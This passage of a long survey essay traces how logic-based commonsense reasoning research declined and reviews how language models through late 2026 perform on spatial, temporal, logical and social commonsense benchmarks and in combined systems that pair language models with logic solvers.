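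The symposium series changed as well. In 2003 the organisers wrote on the Commonsense Reasoning website that they wanted to emphasise representation over algorithms and formal over informal methods. The *Call for Papers* for 2011 still used the title "Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning". By 2017 the organisers had shortened it to "Commonsense Reasoning" and were inviting work on machine learning, and the other keynote speaker that year talked about reasoning with vectors. They announced the next symposium for 2020, and that notice was still on the home page in August 2026. This doesn't prove that the meetings stopped, but the organisers would probably have updated the page if the series were thriving.

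Researchers lost interest in common sense generally, not only in the logical approach to it. According to slides from a 2021 talk at ICLR, a machine learning conference, people in the field around 2017 regarded common sense as a research topic of the 1970s and 1980s that nobody should pursue because it wouldn't work.

The success of machine learning can explain why researchers left and why logic's influence shrank, but it came too late to explain why the theories covered so little before they left. In 2003, 45 years after McCarthy's proposal, the symposium's organisers wrote that they had "little idea" how to build systems that do well at everyday tasks.

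### Proved limits and untried plans

Two of the difficulties are permanent. Deduction from premises that are certain can't produce most everyday conclusions, as Davis accepted in 1990. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing also proved in 1936 that no program can decide every question in first-order logic. Together they rule out the purest form of the programme, in which a general theorem prover answers any everyday question by deduction. They don't rule out programs that use defaults, work to a time limit and sometimes fail to answer.

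Other parts of the programme never had a proper test. Davis and Marcus rated how far each approach to common sense pursued various objectives, including these three:

| Objective | Logic | Frames and scripts | Large projects such as Cyc | Web mining | Crowdsourcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful analysis of basic domains | substantial | little | moderate | little | little |
| Breadth | little | moderate | substantial | substantial | substantial |
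| Independence from experts | little | little | little | substantial | substantial |

No approach put substantial effort into both careful analysis and breadth. Cyc came closest, but without a published evaluation, nobody outside the company can tell how much its record counts against combining the two.

The effort of writing axioms does not fully explain the gap. At the rate of the container study, writing 200,000 axioms would take about a sixth of the work that went into Cyc. But if new defaults keep changing old conclusions, the effort grows faster than the number of axioms, and nobody has measured how much faster.

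### How Mueller and Davis judged the work

Mueller (2014) concluded in *Commonsense Reasoning, 2nd Edition* that the book had described general methods for a wide range of commonsense problems. In *New to the Second Edition*, he reported "intense activity" since 2006 and wrote that the areas covered by his three new chapters had blossomed. But two years later he said that story understanding was no closer to a solution. These judgements are compatible if he thought the methods were ready but the knowledge was missing. In the book's last main chapter, he compares ways of acquiring knowledge and asks how much commonsense knowledge people have.

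Davis and Morgenstern titled their introduction to the March 2004 special issue of *Artificial Intelligence* "Progress in formal commonsense reasoning" (dblp, *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 153*, 2004). The papers that followed covered time and events, causal theories of action, two small test domains called the Zoo World and the Traffic World, and Shanahan's account of how to crack an egg.

By August 2017 Davis was much less positive about the record. He wrote that the fraction of commonsense knowledge covered was "presumably extremely small", and that the effect on practical AI was small and steadily shrinking. But he still expected logic to play an important part in human-level AI eventually, because he thought no other known formalism was adequate for many kinds of commonsense knowledge and many everyday inferences. At the time, the best programs hardly did better than guessing on the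 Winograd schemas.

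## How current models handle the problems Davis and Mueller identified

Although language models have passed the Winograd Schema Challenge, Davis has kept testing them on other tasks. His *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists 14 studies, from one of Google Translate in October 2016 to two of image generators and ChatGPT in July 2025. Such results go out of date quickly. Most detailed studies of common sense cover models from before the summer of 2026, which stronger ones have since replaced.

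### Davis's tests and predictions

In August 2023 Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported testing GPT-4 on 105 original science and mathematics problems at high-school and college level. The model could use the calculation service Wolfram Alpha and run programs it wrote. In September 2024 Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a long chain of reasoning before answering. It did much better than GPT-4 but was "still considerably short of perfect", and it often made mistakes on problems that involved spatial reasoning.

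Some of these errors reappear in Marcus and Davis's January 2025 essay *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*. (The essay calls the model "GPT-4o-preview", probably a mistake for o1-preview.) The model's answers implied that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth, although that side always faces away from us. The model also confused the upswing of a pendulum with the downswing, and things moving apart with things moving together. These questions need almost no arithmetic, but they require a rough idea of where things are, which Davis's theories of space try to describe.

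Marcus and Davis accepted that newer models no longer made the mistakes they had found in GPT-3 in 2020. They argued that developers could fix any single example, but new ones kept appearing because nobody had found a robust solution. They also predicted that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would not work well without major progress in common sense, and that such progress might require "wholesale revisions" in how researchers approach AI. Their evidence included a test of 175 office tasks, in which the best model, Claude 3.5, completed 24%. One agent could not find the person it needed on the company's chat system, so it gave another user that person's name.

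The prediction about agents has held up badly, at least for programming, where agents now complete long software tasks while still running on language models. Davis's doubts about mathematics also became outdated quickly. His *Writings for a general audience* lists an article he wrote with Marcus in April 2025, "Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated". Their July 2025 article is about DeepMind and OpenAI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

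Current models routinely handle several examples that Davis and Marcus used in 2015 to show what machines lacked. They choose the right German verb for "The electrician is working" and for "The telephone is working." They answer that sticking a pin in a carrot makes a hole in the carrot, not the pin, and they can explain why a horse's head in a producer's bed is a threat. But the examples and their answers have been in print for more than ten years, so correct replies may be partly recall, and newly written questions are better evidence.

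### Rare situations

If common sense has a long tail, a model might answer a familiar question correctly and fail on an unusual version of it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). They wrote 544 prompts, some with pictures, that they expected most people to find easy. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

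The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. On a stricter score, which counts a family of prompts only if the model is consistently right across it, the five averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. None of the five failed every prompt in a family, so each could do every kind of task, though not every time.

This is the most current evidence available, but only 16 of the 544 prompts are about common sense and physical reasoning. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The scores therefore reflect known weak spots and understate how reliable the models are on ordinary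 easy questions.

Models also have trouble telling rare events from impossible ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (June 2025) reports that language models' predictions "do not reliably differentiate impossible from improbable events". People rarely write about either kind of event, so word frequency is a poor guide to the difference. Davis's container theory distinguishes them exactly, as it does for the beetle under the cup.

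### Incomplete information about space and objects

Anthony Cohn, one of the inventors of the RCC-8 relations between regions, has worked with Robert Blackwell to test language models on them. In their first large study, *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?* (2024), no model did particularly well, though all did better than chance.

In May 2026 they published a much larger test. Cohn and Blackwell (2026), in *QSTRBench*, put 1,806 questions about nine systems of spatial and temporal relations to 32 models. Each prompt first describes the relations in words and then asks one of three kinds of question:

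- Converse: if x is related to y in a certain way, how is y related to x?
- Composition: given how x is related to y and y to z, what are all the possible relations between x and z?
- Neighbours: if x and y move or change shape continuously, which relations could come next?

A model gets credit only if it names every correct relation and no others. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, got 92% right when it was set to reason at length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from January 2024, got 6%. The best results differed a good deal between systems:

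| System | What its relations describe | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point algebra | Which of two moments comes first | 100% | GPT-5.2 and others |
| Cardinal directions | Compass direction from one point to another | 100% | GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Allen's intervals | How two stretches of time are ordered | 99% | GPT-5.2 |
| INDU | The same, and which stretch is longer | 98% | GPT-5.2 |
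| RCC-8 | Whether regions touch, overlap or contain one another | 94% | GPT-5 |
| RCC-22 | The same, and whether one region lies in another's hollow | 79% | Grok 4 |

The models did worst on RCC-22, which, unlike RCC-8, distinguishes soup in a bowl from soup spilled down the outside. Even GPT-5.2 was inconsistent on it, answering 78% of the questions correctly on average over three runs but only 67% correctly in all three.

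Questions about neighbours, the relations that can come directly after a given one, were usually the hardest. GPT-5 gave 14 wrong answers on RCC-8 over three runs, 13 of them to these questions. GPT-5.2 always left out equality when listing the relations that can follow a partial overlap. Equality belongs on the list because two identical sheets of paper that partly overlap can slide until their edges match. Davis's proof about the fish in the divided lake also depends on which relations a moving thing must pass through.

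The models do well only when they work the answer out at length. GPT-5.1 produced an average of 24 tokens (words or parts of words) per question and scored 22%, far below the versions before and after it. GPT-5 averaged 4,149 tokens. The benchmark compares the models with random guessing, which almost never gives the right set of relations. Untrained people would probably find many of the questions difficult too, so a score of 92% may be higher than most adults would get.

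Answering questions about pictures is closer to what a child does without effort. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples from a test that the company built with Scale AI and announced in October. One shows a long shelf of law journals and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said in all three attempts that there was too little space. Another shows horses pulling ploughs. All three models said the chains were slack, although they are taut and bearing the load. The company chose these examples because the models fail on them, so they show that such errors still occurred in autumn 2026 but not how often.

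### Negation and logical combination

*LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (Junias and Pacheco, January 2026) tests how well language models handle "and", "or" and "not", which logic handles perfectly. Junias and Pacheco took about 5,000 questions from an existing commonsense test and had a language model write plausible and implausible answers to each. A program then joined the answers in pairs with "and", "or" or "neither … nor".

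*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) reproduces one of the questions, which asks where people throw confetti from the rooftops. The correct choice is "Neither indoor gatherings nor isolated parks", since both are implausible. The other three choices are wrong because each includes a plausible answer, such as festive parades.

The models' scores in this table are macro-F1, which here nearly equals the percentage of correct answers. The models had no practice on the task except where stated. In the mixed questions, different choices use different connectives. All figures are rounded to the nearest whole number.

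| | And | Or | Neither … nor | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 71 | 13 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84 | 77 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 83 | 70 | 40 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the task | 94 | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| People, ten questions of each kind | 90 | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| Answer key, as checked by annotators | 89 | 96 | 74 | 88 |

Two of the three untrained models did worse on "neither … nor" than the 25% expected from random guessing among four choices. They probably favored the wrong choices because those mention things that suit the question, such as parades, while the correct one mentions only things that don't.

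The weakness is probably smaller than the table suggests. Annotators agreed with only 73.6% of the answer key for "neither … nor", so no system that reasoned correctly could score much above that without learning the key's mistakes. People scored 70% on their ten questions. People don't normally answer a "where" question with two places where the thing does not happen, so the format adds its own difficulty. A small model learned the format easily with practice, and Gemini's score rose by 16 points from one version to the next. All the models in the table are from 2025 or earlier, and the two from Google are its faster, cheaper kind.

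### Hidden assumptions in a question

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), published in March, is a test of 100 questions in 20 categories. Its opening example is whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency just across the street. You have to drive, because the car has to get there. A similar question, about whether to walk or drive to a car wash, had already spread widely online after most of the 53 models tested by the company Opper AI recommended walking.

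Mueller's event calculus gives the right answer. The goal is HoldsAt(At(Car, Agency), t). Walking moves the person but not the car, so a solver would never find a plan in which the customer only walks. This is an everyday case of the frame problem, because the answer depends on what an action doesn't change. But someone first has to translate "return my rental car" into that goal, a step Mueller did by hand.

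Tang put the questions to eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and another language model judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.3% when it used extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before replying. GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% with the same kind of setting, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.7%. These categories bear on the problems that Davis and Mueller studied:

| Category | The mistake it invites | Average of eight models | Best model |
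|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit physical constraint | Forgetting that an object has to be there | 40.0% | 73% |
| Wrong vantage point | Trying to observe something from where it is out of sight | 40.0% | 67% |
| Default assumptions | Filling in a stereotype, such as a male surgeon | 51.7% | 87% |
| Social intent | Taking a request or sarcasm literally | 56.7% | 80% |
| Negation and exceptions | Losing track of nested negatives | 60.8% | 73% |
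| Time limits | Recommending an action when it is already too late | 78.3% | 100% |
| Tracking states | Going by an event's name and not by its result | 80.0% | 93% |

The two GPT-4o models lower most of the averages. Each category has only five questions. Tang reports running each question ten times, but the total of 300 answers per model implies three runs, so each category score is based on about 15 answers. Tang designed the questions so that an adult could answer them in seconds but did not test them on people.

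SimpleBench has a human baseline and more recent scores. It consists of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them with a trick. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The first four scores below come from an older copy of the SimpleBench leaderboard and from a June 2026 newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, and the last two from the website Tabbit:

| When | Model | Score |
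|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 61.6% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| Second half of 2026 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| Second half of 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

SimpleBench's makers have crossed out their website's claim that people still did better than models. The human average comes from only nine people answering 25 questions each, so chance alone could move it by about five points either way. The best models have caught up with these nine people, but the difference is too small to show that the models are ahead.

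### Other minds

The evidence on how well models reason about other minds is more limited. BrainBench's social intent category tests whether models notice, for example, that a remark is really a request. The eight models averaged 56.7%, and GPT-5.4 with extended thinking reached 80%. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score by 27 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 33, more than in any other category. With about 15 answers per model, these gains amount to four or five answers.

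The October picture test also includes a social question. The picture shows a small aircraft in a hangar with several people around it, and the models have to decide whether they are visitors or crew. The open access panels show that they are crew preparing the plane, but the same three models answered "visitors" on every attempt. Answering correctly requires inferring people's purposes from what they have done, as readers do with the thief of the Mona Lisa.

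*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) asked 35 models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, whether they agreed with various statements and whether most people would agree. The models gave different answers to the two questions only about 10% of the time. Distinguishing one's own answer from other people's is a very simple case of reasoning about another mind, and the models seldom did it.

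None of these tests is nearly as complex as the scene from *The Godfather*, in which Davis found six nested layers, or the polite conversation around a secret engagement in *Sense and Sensibility*.

### Whose common sense?

A test with an answer key assumes that sensible people agree on the answers. Nguyen and colleagues questioned this assumption with ratings from 2,046 people on 4,407 short statements, each rated by about 23 people. Twelve of 21 raters agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". For a different statement, 89% of raters agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, and all of them thought that most others would agree.

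Nguyen and colleagues score the common sense of a person or model by two proportions: how often their opinion matches the majority's, and how often they correctly predict what the majority thinks. The score is the square root of the product of the two. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the people, and 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person. Larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones in the same family, but some small models did as well as GPT-4.

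This is a serious objection to tests that rely on proverbs or social opinions. It matters less for the knowledge Davis had in mind, since he restricted common sense to what a typical seven-year-old knows. People in the study agreed more about simple, literal statements than about figures of speech, and hardly anyone would dispute that the beetle stays under the cup.

Test designers have also assumed that people score close to 100%. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (*Open Mind*, 2026) re-examines a claim that language models lag behind people in understanding very simple statements. It finds that the original study overestimated the people and underestimated the models. People and models both had the most trouble with questions that invite a reasonable inference the statement does not strictly support. People scored 70% on "neither … nor" questions, which is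 another reason not to call a question trivial before testing it on people.

### Questions that models have seen before

Test questions and their answers often end up on the web, where developers get training text, so a high score may reflect memorized answers. The car wash question is an obvious risk because so many people discussed it. Kelly and colleagues tried to limit this problem by writing new questions and publishing only about a fifth of them.

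Cohn and Blackwell measured the effect of prior knowledge more directly by changing the names and descriptions of the relations they gave to o1, a model from December 2024. With no description of the RCC-8 relations, o1 still got 81% right, so it must have learned about them in training. But it got 80% right when the researchers swapped the relations' names, which shows that it could also follow the prompt. When they replaced the names with invented words and the descriptions with small diagrams made of typed characters, its score dropped to 53%.

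That drop may have happened because the model could no longer draw on its training, or just because it reads diagrams badly. On RCC-22, scores were highest with invented words, which counts against memory as the main explanation there. Leakage therefore inflates some scores, but it cannot account for the whole rise since 2024.

### Which errors the theories predict

The results on spatial and temporal relations fit Davis's account well. He thought time was close to solved and found that shape made space much harder. Models make almost no mistakes about the order of events or compass directions, which only require comparing numbers. They make a few mistakes about contact and containment, and many when hollows matter. On BrainBench, models also did better on time limits and tracking states than on physical constraints and lines of sight, though the numbers are small.

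The rental car question shows a failure to withdraw a default. Walking is normally the sensible way to cross a street, but not when the car has to cross too. Tang argues that the models have the necessary knowledge, for instance that a car must be present at a repair shop, but fail to use it. The gains from extended thinking on social questions support this view, because thinking for longer adds no new facts. For these questions, the difficulty is still picking out the facts that matter, the problem Bar-Hillel raised.

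However, extended thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics questions by 27 points, or about four answers, and Claude Opus 4.6's score on questions about the exact scope of a word by 20 points.

Other errors are the opposite of what the theories would suggest. A program that works with logical formulas never confuses "neither" with "both", but the models of 2025 often did. Models also deal easily with vague words, likely causes and ambiguous pronouns, where logic made the least progress. The most common remaining errors in *Humanity's First Exam*, such as miscounting mugs, are visual mistakes. Davis and Mueller's theories don't predict these mistakes because they start from a description of the scene.

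## Whether explicit theories of common sense are still needed

The best models of late 2026 answer most everyday questions correctly, though nobody wrote axioms for them. In 2017 Davis argued that axioms were still worth writing because, for many kinds of commonsense knowledge, a logical language is "the only epistemically adequate representation known". He meant that no other known notation can be used in practice to record what a person knows.

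### What else could express everyday knowledge

Moore (1982) made an early form of this argument in *The Role Of Logic In Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning*. He pointed out that only systems based on formal logic and deduction had dealt with incomplete knowledge at the time. For example, a formula can record that Sarah is married to either Martin or Jimmy, which a family tree cannot do. Davis did not accept neural networks as a rival notation. A network stores its knowledge as numbers, and he thought people could only occasionally match a single number to a feature of the world, and could rarely if ever match any part of a network to a general rule.

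English is a more serious alternative to logic. Like logic, it can express that Sarah is married to Martin or Jimmy. Davis distinguished the two because English grammar is intricate and the meaning of a word such as "in" depends on context. These features are difficult for a theorem prover, but language models can now handle them. Logic still has the advantage that fixed rules determine exactly what follows from a formula.

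A more radical reply to Davis is that a system can act on knowledge that nobody can write down, as people do. Davis had noticed that anyone can see why a bump on a screw causes trouble, though few people could describe the screw's shape. According to *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), learning common sense from data has turned out to be easier than formalising it, and language models do much better than logical formalisations on reasoning benchmarks.

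This reply refutes the strongest of the three claims a logical theory can make, that intelligent programs would work largely by proving theorems from stored sentences. Language models answer everyday questions without doing so. The reply does not affect the weakest claim, which concerns only what a system must know.

The middle claim, that a program would share the theory's concepts, needs evidence from inside the networks. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a way to look for it. A language model reads simulated stories about four people, three objects and six rooms. After each sentence, a decoder uses the network's internal numbers to predict where each person and object is and who holds each object. Mueller's axioms about Lisa's newspaper use the same fluents. If Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden, the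 decoder should place the ball in the garden, although the last sentence doesn't mention the ball. Successful decoding would show that the network carries this information, but not that it uses the information to answer questions.

### Giving the deduction to a solver

Lenat and Marcus suggested in 2023 that combining Cyc with language models could improve both, but they reported no experiments. Tammet's *Extending Automated Deduction for Commonsense Reasoning* (2020) had already worked out what a theorem prover would need in such a combined system. Machine learning would build the knowledge base and translate questions into logic, and the prover would find the answers.

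One obstacle was that large knowledge bases contradict themselves, and in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction. To answer "What is fast?", Tammet's prover adds the rule fast(X) → answer(X) and searches for proofs that end in a statement such as answer(tweety). A contradiction that doesn't involve the answer predicate shows that the knowledge base is inconsistent, so the prover discards that proof and keeps searching. Tammet also gave each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. The simplest version multiplies the confidences along a proof, so a conclusion from two independent statements with confidence 0.9 has confidence 0.81, and long chains count for less than they do in default logic.

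The plan still lacked a suitable knowledge base. Tammet looked at ConceptNet, NELL, OpenCyc and several others, and found nothing that would let a program derive that birds fly but dead birds and penguins don't. Most basic facts about family relationships were missing too.

In newer systems, a language model writes the logic afresh for each problem. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, used answer set programming, which can express defaults. Their system works in a loop:

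1. The language model reads the problem and writes a program, with the help of a short guide to the programming language.
2. A solver runs the program and returns its answer or an error message.
3. The language model either accepts the result or rewrites the program, and the loop repeats.

They tested five models from 2025, with the same general instructions for every task. The scores are average percentages of correct answers:

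| Task | Models alone | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Logic grid puzzles, up to 12 by 12 | 24.2 | 71.3 |
| Unusual Sudoku puzzles | 8.4 | 59.8 |
| Blocks-world planning in disguised words | 64.2 | 72.6 |
| Defaults: is the conclusion true in every model? | 59.0 | 90.5 |
| Defaults: is it true in at least one? | 52.9 | 81.0 |
| Conflicting rules with stated priorities | 84.7 | 82.4 |
| Average, including a second set of grid puzzles | 51.3 | 78.0 |

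Most of the gain came from the corrections, since the first drafts averaged only 54.6%. On the puzzles, 59% of the reasoning models' faulty first drafts had syntax errors and would not run, a share that fell to 7% after revision. Nearly all the remaining faulty programs ran but gave a wrong answer, or gave none because they contradicted themselves. The language model also has to judge whether the result is right, and its judgement can be poor. About 5% of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted were wrong, as were 37% of those DeepSeek V3 accepted.

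Ishay and Lee also tried a solver that uses monotonic logic. Without the guide, it beat answer set programming on the grid puzzles, but it scored about 35% on the questions about defaults, where guessing would score 33%. It usually answered "unknown", because a monotonic solver given the rule "A if B, unless C" cannot conclude A without a proof that C is false.

Stronger models might gain less from a solver, because they make fewer mistakes without one. These problems also include all the rules needed to solve them, unlike ordinary stories. Ishay and Lee leave open whether the method would work on ambiguous or open-ended problems.

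### Stories in the event calculus

Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, built a system closer to Mueller's. The language model Llama 3.3 70B translates each sentence into an event, such as go_to(mary, bathroom). The system starts with two simplified event calculus rules for how fluents start and persist. When it answers a question wrongly, a second program searches for the shortest set of extra rules that would give the right answer. For example, if Daniel goes to the kitchen and then to the bedroom, the system needs rules that place him in the bedroom and no longer in the kitchen.

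They tested the system on bAbI, a set of 20 tasks with simple computer-generated stories. It learned to answer 15 of the tasks perfectly without help. A person had to help with two others, by defining how to count what someone is carrying and by simplifying the rules for left, right, above and below. An earlier system with handwritten rules was at least as accurate on all 17 tasks, so the new system's benefit was that it needed less human work. Borroto and colleagues compared their system only with other logic-based ones, so their scores don't show what the solver adds to the language model.

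Two of the three unsolved tasks involve following objects as people move them, as in the story of Lisa's newspaper. The program has to learn several unstated facts at once, such as that a person is in a place after going there. Mueller covered most of the newspaper story with six handwritten axioms. The third task involves people giving things to one another, and there were too many possible rules to search.

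Other researchers have translated stories about what people know and believe into a planning language. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) explains that this kind of translation suits language models because the test stories are already sequences of entrances, exits, remarks and moved objects. But a translation can still be subtly wrong, for example by letting a character hear a remark made while she was out of the room. The horse's head scene in *The Godfather* would be much harder to translate, because most of what matters in it is not an event shown on screen.

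### Premises that nobody states

The best evidence on whether missing axioms are still the bottleneck comes from *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026). One of its examples is a children's exercise that asks whether the arctic fox's brown coat turns white in winter because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. A solver given only the text answers "unknown", because the text doesn't mention that white surfaces reflect light.

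The ARGOS system uses a language model to supply the missing premises. The solver first lists every basic fact that follows from the text. The language model then takes one or two of these facts and completes a rule, such as "if the fox turns white, it reflects the sun". It also rates how obvious and relevant the rule is, and the system keeps the rule if both ratings are high enough. The solver then runs again. In the worked example, three added rules are enough to show that the statement about the fox is false.

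ARGOS also asks the language model to answer the question directly several times, and accepts the answer if enough of the attempts agree. Its answers therefore don't always come from a proof. These are the percentages of correct true-or-false answers with Llama 3 8B, a small model:

| Test | Translation and solver only | Model alone, majority of 20 answers | ARGOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, logic problems written by people | 43 | 71 | 81 |
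| CLUTRR, family relationships | 50 | 69 | 76 |
| QuAIL, reading comprehension | 53 | 68 | 82 |
| CosmosQA, reading comprehension | 35 | 81 | 83 |

The solver did no better than guessing without the extra premises, even though Cotnareanu and colleagues had excluded problems with faulty translations. Missing axioms were therefore what limited the solver, but a language model could supply many of them. On the family questions, it supplied at least one fact needed for the proof in 65% of the problems, and no added rule led to a wrong conclusion when the researchers checked it against the full set of family rules. Tammet had found little knowledge of this kind in the existing databases.

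Translation still matters for untidy text. Putting the faulty translations back in lowered the score from 80% to 78% on FOLIO, but from 82% to 73% on QuAIL, whose texts come partly from web forums.

Language models seem better at noticing that a premise is missing than at working out which of the others matter. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) removed between one and four necessary axioms from theories about categories. Models scored about 0.93 out of 1 at detecting the gaps, but their ability to pick out the relevant axioms among those left fell by up to 38% as more were removed.

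People may also disagree about the missing premise. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) treats unstated premises as beliefs that vary from person to person, and samples as few of them as possible to find the answer. This approach suits social questions better than questions about closed boxes.

### Can models write the theories themselves?

The rules that ARGOS adds concern one fox or one family, while Davis's axioms hold for every container. General axioms are riskier. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) had two models write axioms to help decide whether one sentence follows from another. Most of gpt-oss-120b's axioms were accurate, but Llama 3.1 70B wrote more false axioms than true ones, particularly on the harder of two sets of questions. Using axioms only where they seemed helpful raised accuracy by 3.87% to 8.5%. Axioms that were too general could introduce errors,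 the difficulty Davis and Marcus illustrated with the pin and the carrot.

In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), a model writes one theory for a whole set of questions. It has up to an hour to write rules, run them on training examples and fix them. The researchers then score the finished theory on examples the model has not seen. One set, CLEVRER, contains questions about videos of colliding objects. A theory written for it comes close to machine-written axioms for everyday physics, but it can score well by fitting the simple objects in those videos.

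Language models have also written theories in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step of a proof. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), agents built on language models wrote Lean models of 25 games and proved facts about them. *Lean4Physics* (2025) is a framework for university physics in Lean. Games have exact rules and university physics has agreed equations, so an author knows what the axioms should be, but there are no agreed axioms for everyday things such as cups, bags and hands.

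A proof checker can't supply that list either, because it checks only that a conclusion follows from the axioms. If an axiom allows a cup to rest in mid-air, the proofs that use it are still valid. Much of the work in Davis's container study was choosing definitions and axioms that are true of real objects. A model could propose these much faster, but someone would still have to test them against examples, as Davis did with his collections of obvious inferences.

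### Common sense for the unexpected

Brachman and Levesque regard common sense as a faculty for coping when a routine breaks down. Even a complete theory of containers would leave out this ability, which they consider most important. People brush their teeth, walk the dog and drive to work with little thought. When something unusual happens, they draw on past experience to explain it quickly or to choose what to do next. If that doesn't work, they turn to slower, more careful analysis.

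Brachman and Levesque therefore want researchers to study when common sense should take over, how it finds relevant knowledge, and when it should stop. They also want research on how people store and generalise experiences, how machines could learn commonsense knowledge, and how a system could explain its actions and take advice. They think nobody should deploy an autonomous system that lacks common sense. They accept that psychologists have published surprisingly little on common sense in adults, so the idea that it is a separate faculty is still a hypothesis.

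Language models now do some of what Brachman and Levesque asked for. They can use advice given in plain English and generate reasons for their answers, although those reasons may not match how they reached the answers. But a model that recommends walking to return a rental car has followed a routine without detecting that the case is unusual. Extended thinking raised BrainBench scores in some categories and lowered them in others, so deciding when to think harder is still a problem, as Brachman and Levesque expected. Even so, current models have come much further without a separate faculty for common sense than Brachman and Levesque's paper would suggest.

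### What a theory adds to a correct answer

An explicit theory is more useful when a model's answer is hard to check than when the user can see that it is right. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring arguments for and against a conclusion, shows how a person can inspect the reasoning in the harder cases. A language model turns a request in plain English into a formal rule, which the user sees before the program applies it, and a separate engine works out what follows. A user who disagrees with the result can find the rule responsible and change it, which nobody can do with a language model's weights.

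A theory can also give guarantees. The proof that an object stays inside a rigid closed box covers every such box, including shapes that no one has tested. A language model that gets 98% of test questions right could still get the next one wrong. However, the proof applies only if the box really is rigid and closed, and in a combined system a language model usually judges that. Davis's container theory also can't answer many ordinary questions, such as whether someone can pick up a cup, and a usually reliable model is more useful for those.

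Theories are also useful for testing models. *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (2025) used a logical theory of actions to check plots written by language models. A solver was given the rules of the story world, the starting situation, the ending and the planned events. If it could not satisfy all of these together, the plot contained an impossible step or did not lead to the ending. Cohn and Blackwell's questions about spatial relations also have exact answers, because the relations are defined mathematically. The "neither … nor" questions relied on judgements of plausibility, and their answer key was less reliable. A theory used as a test needs to cover only the domain being tested, so Davis's microworlds are large enough.
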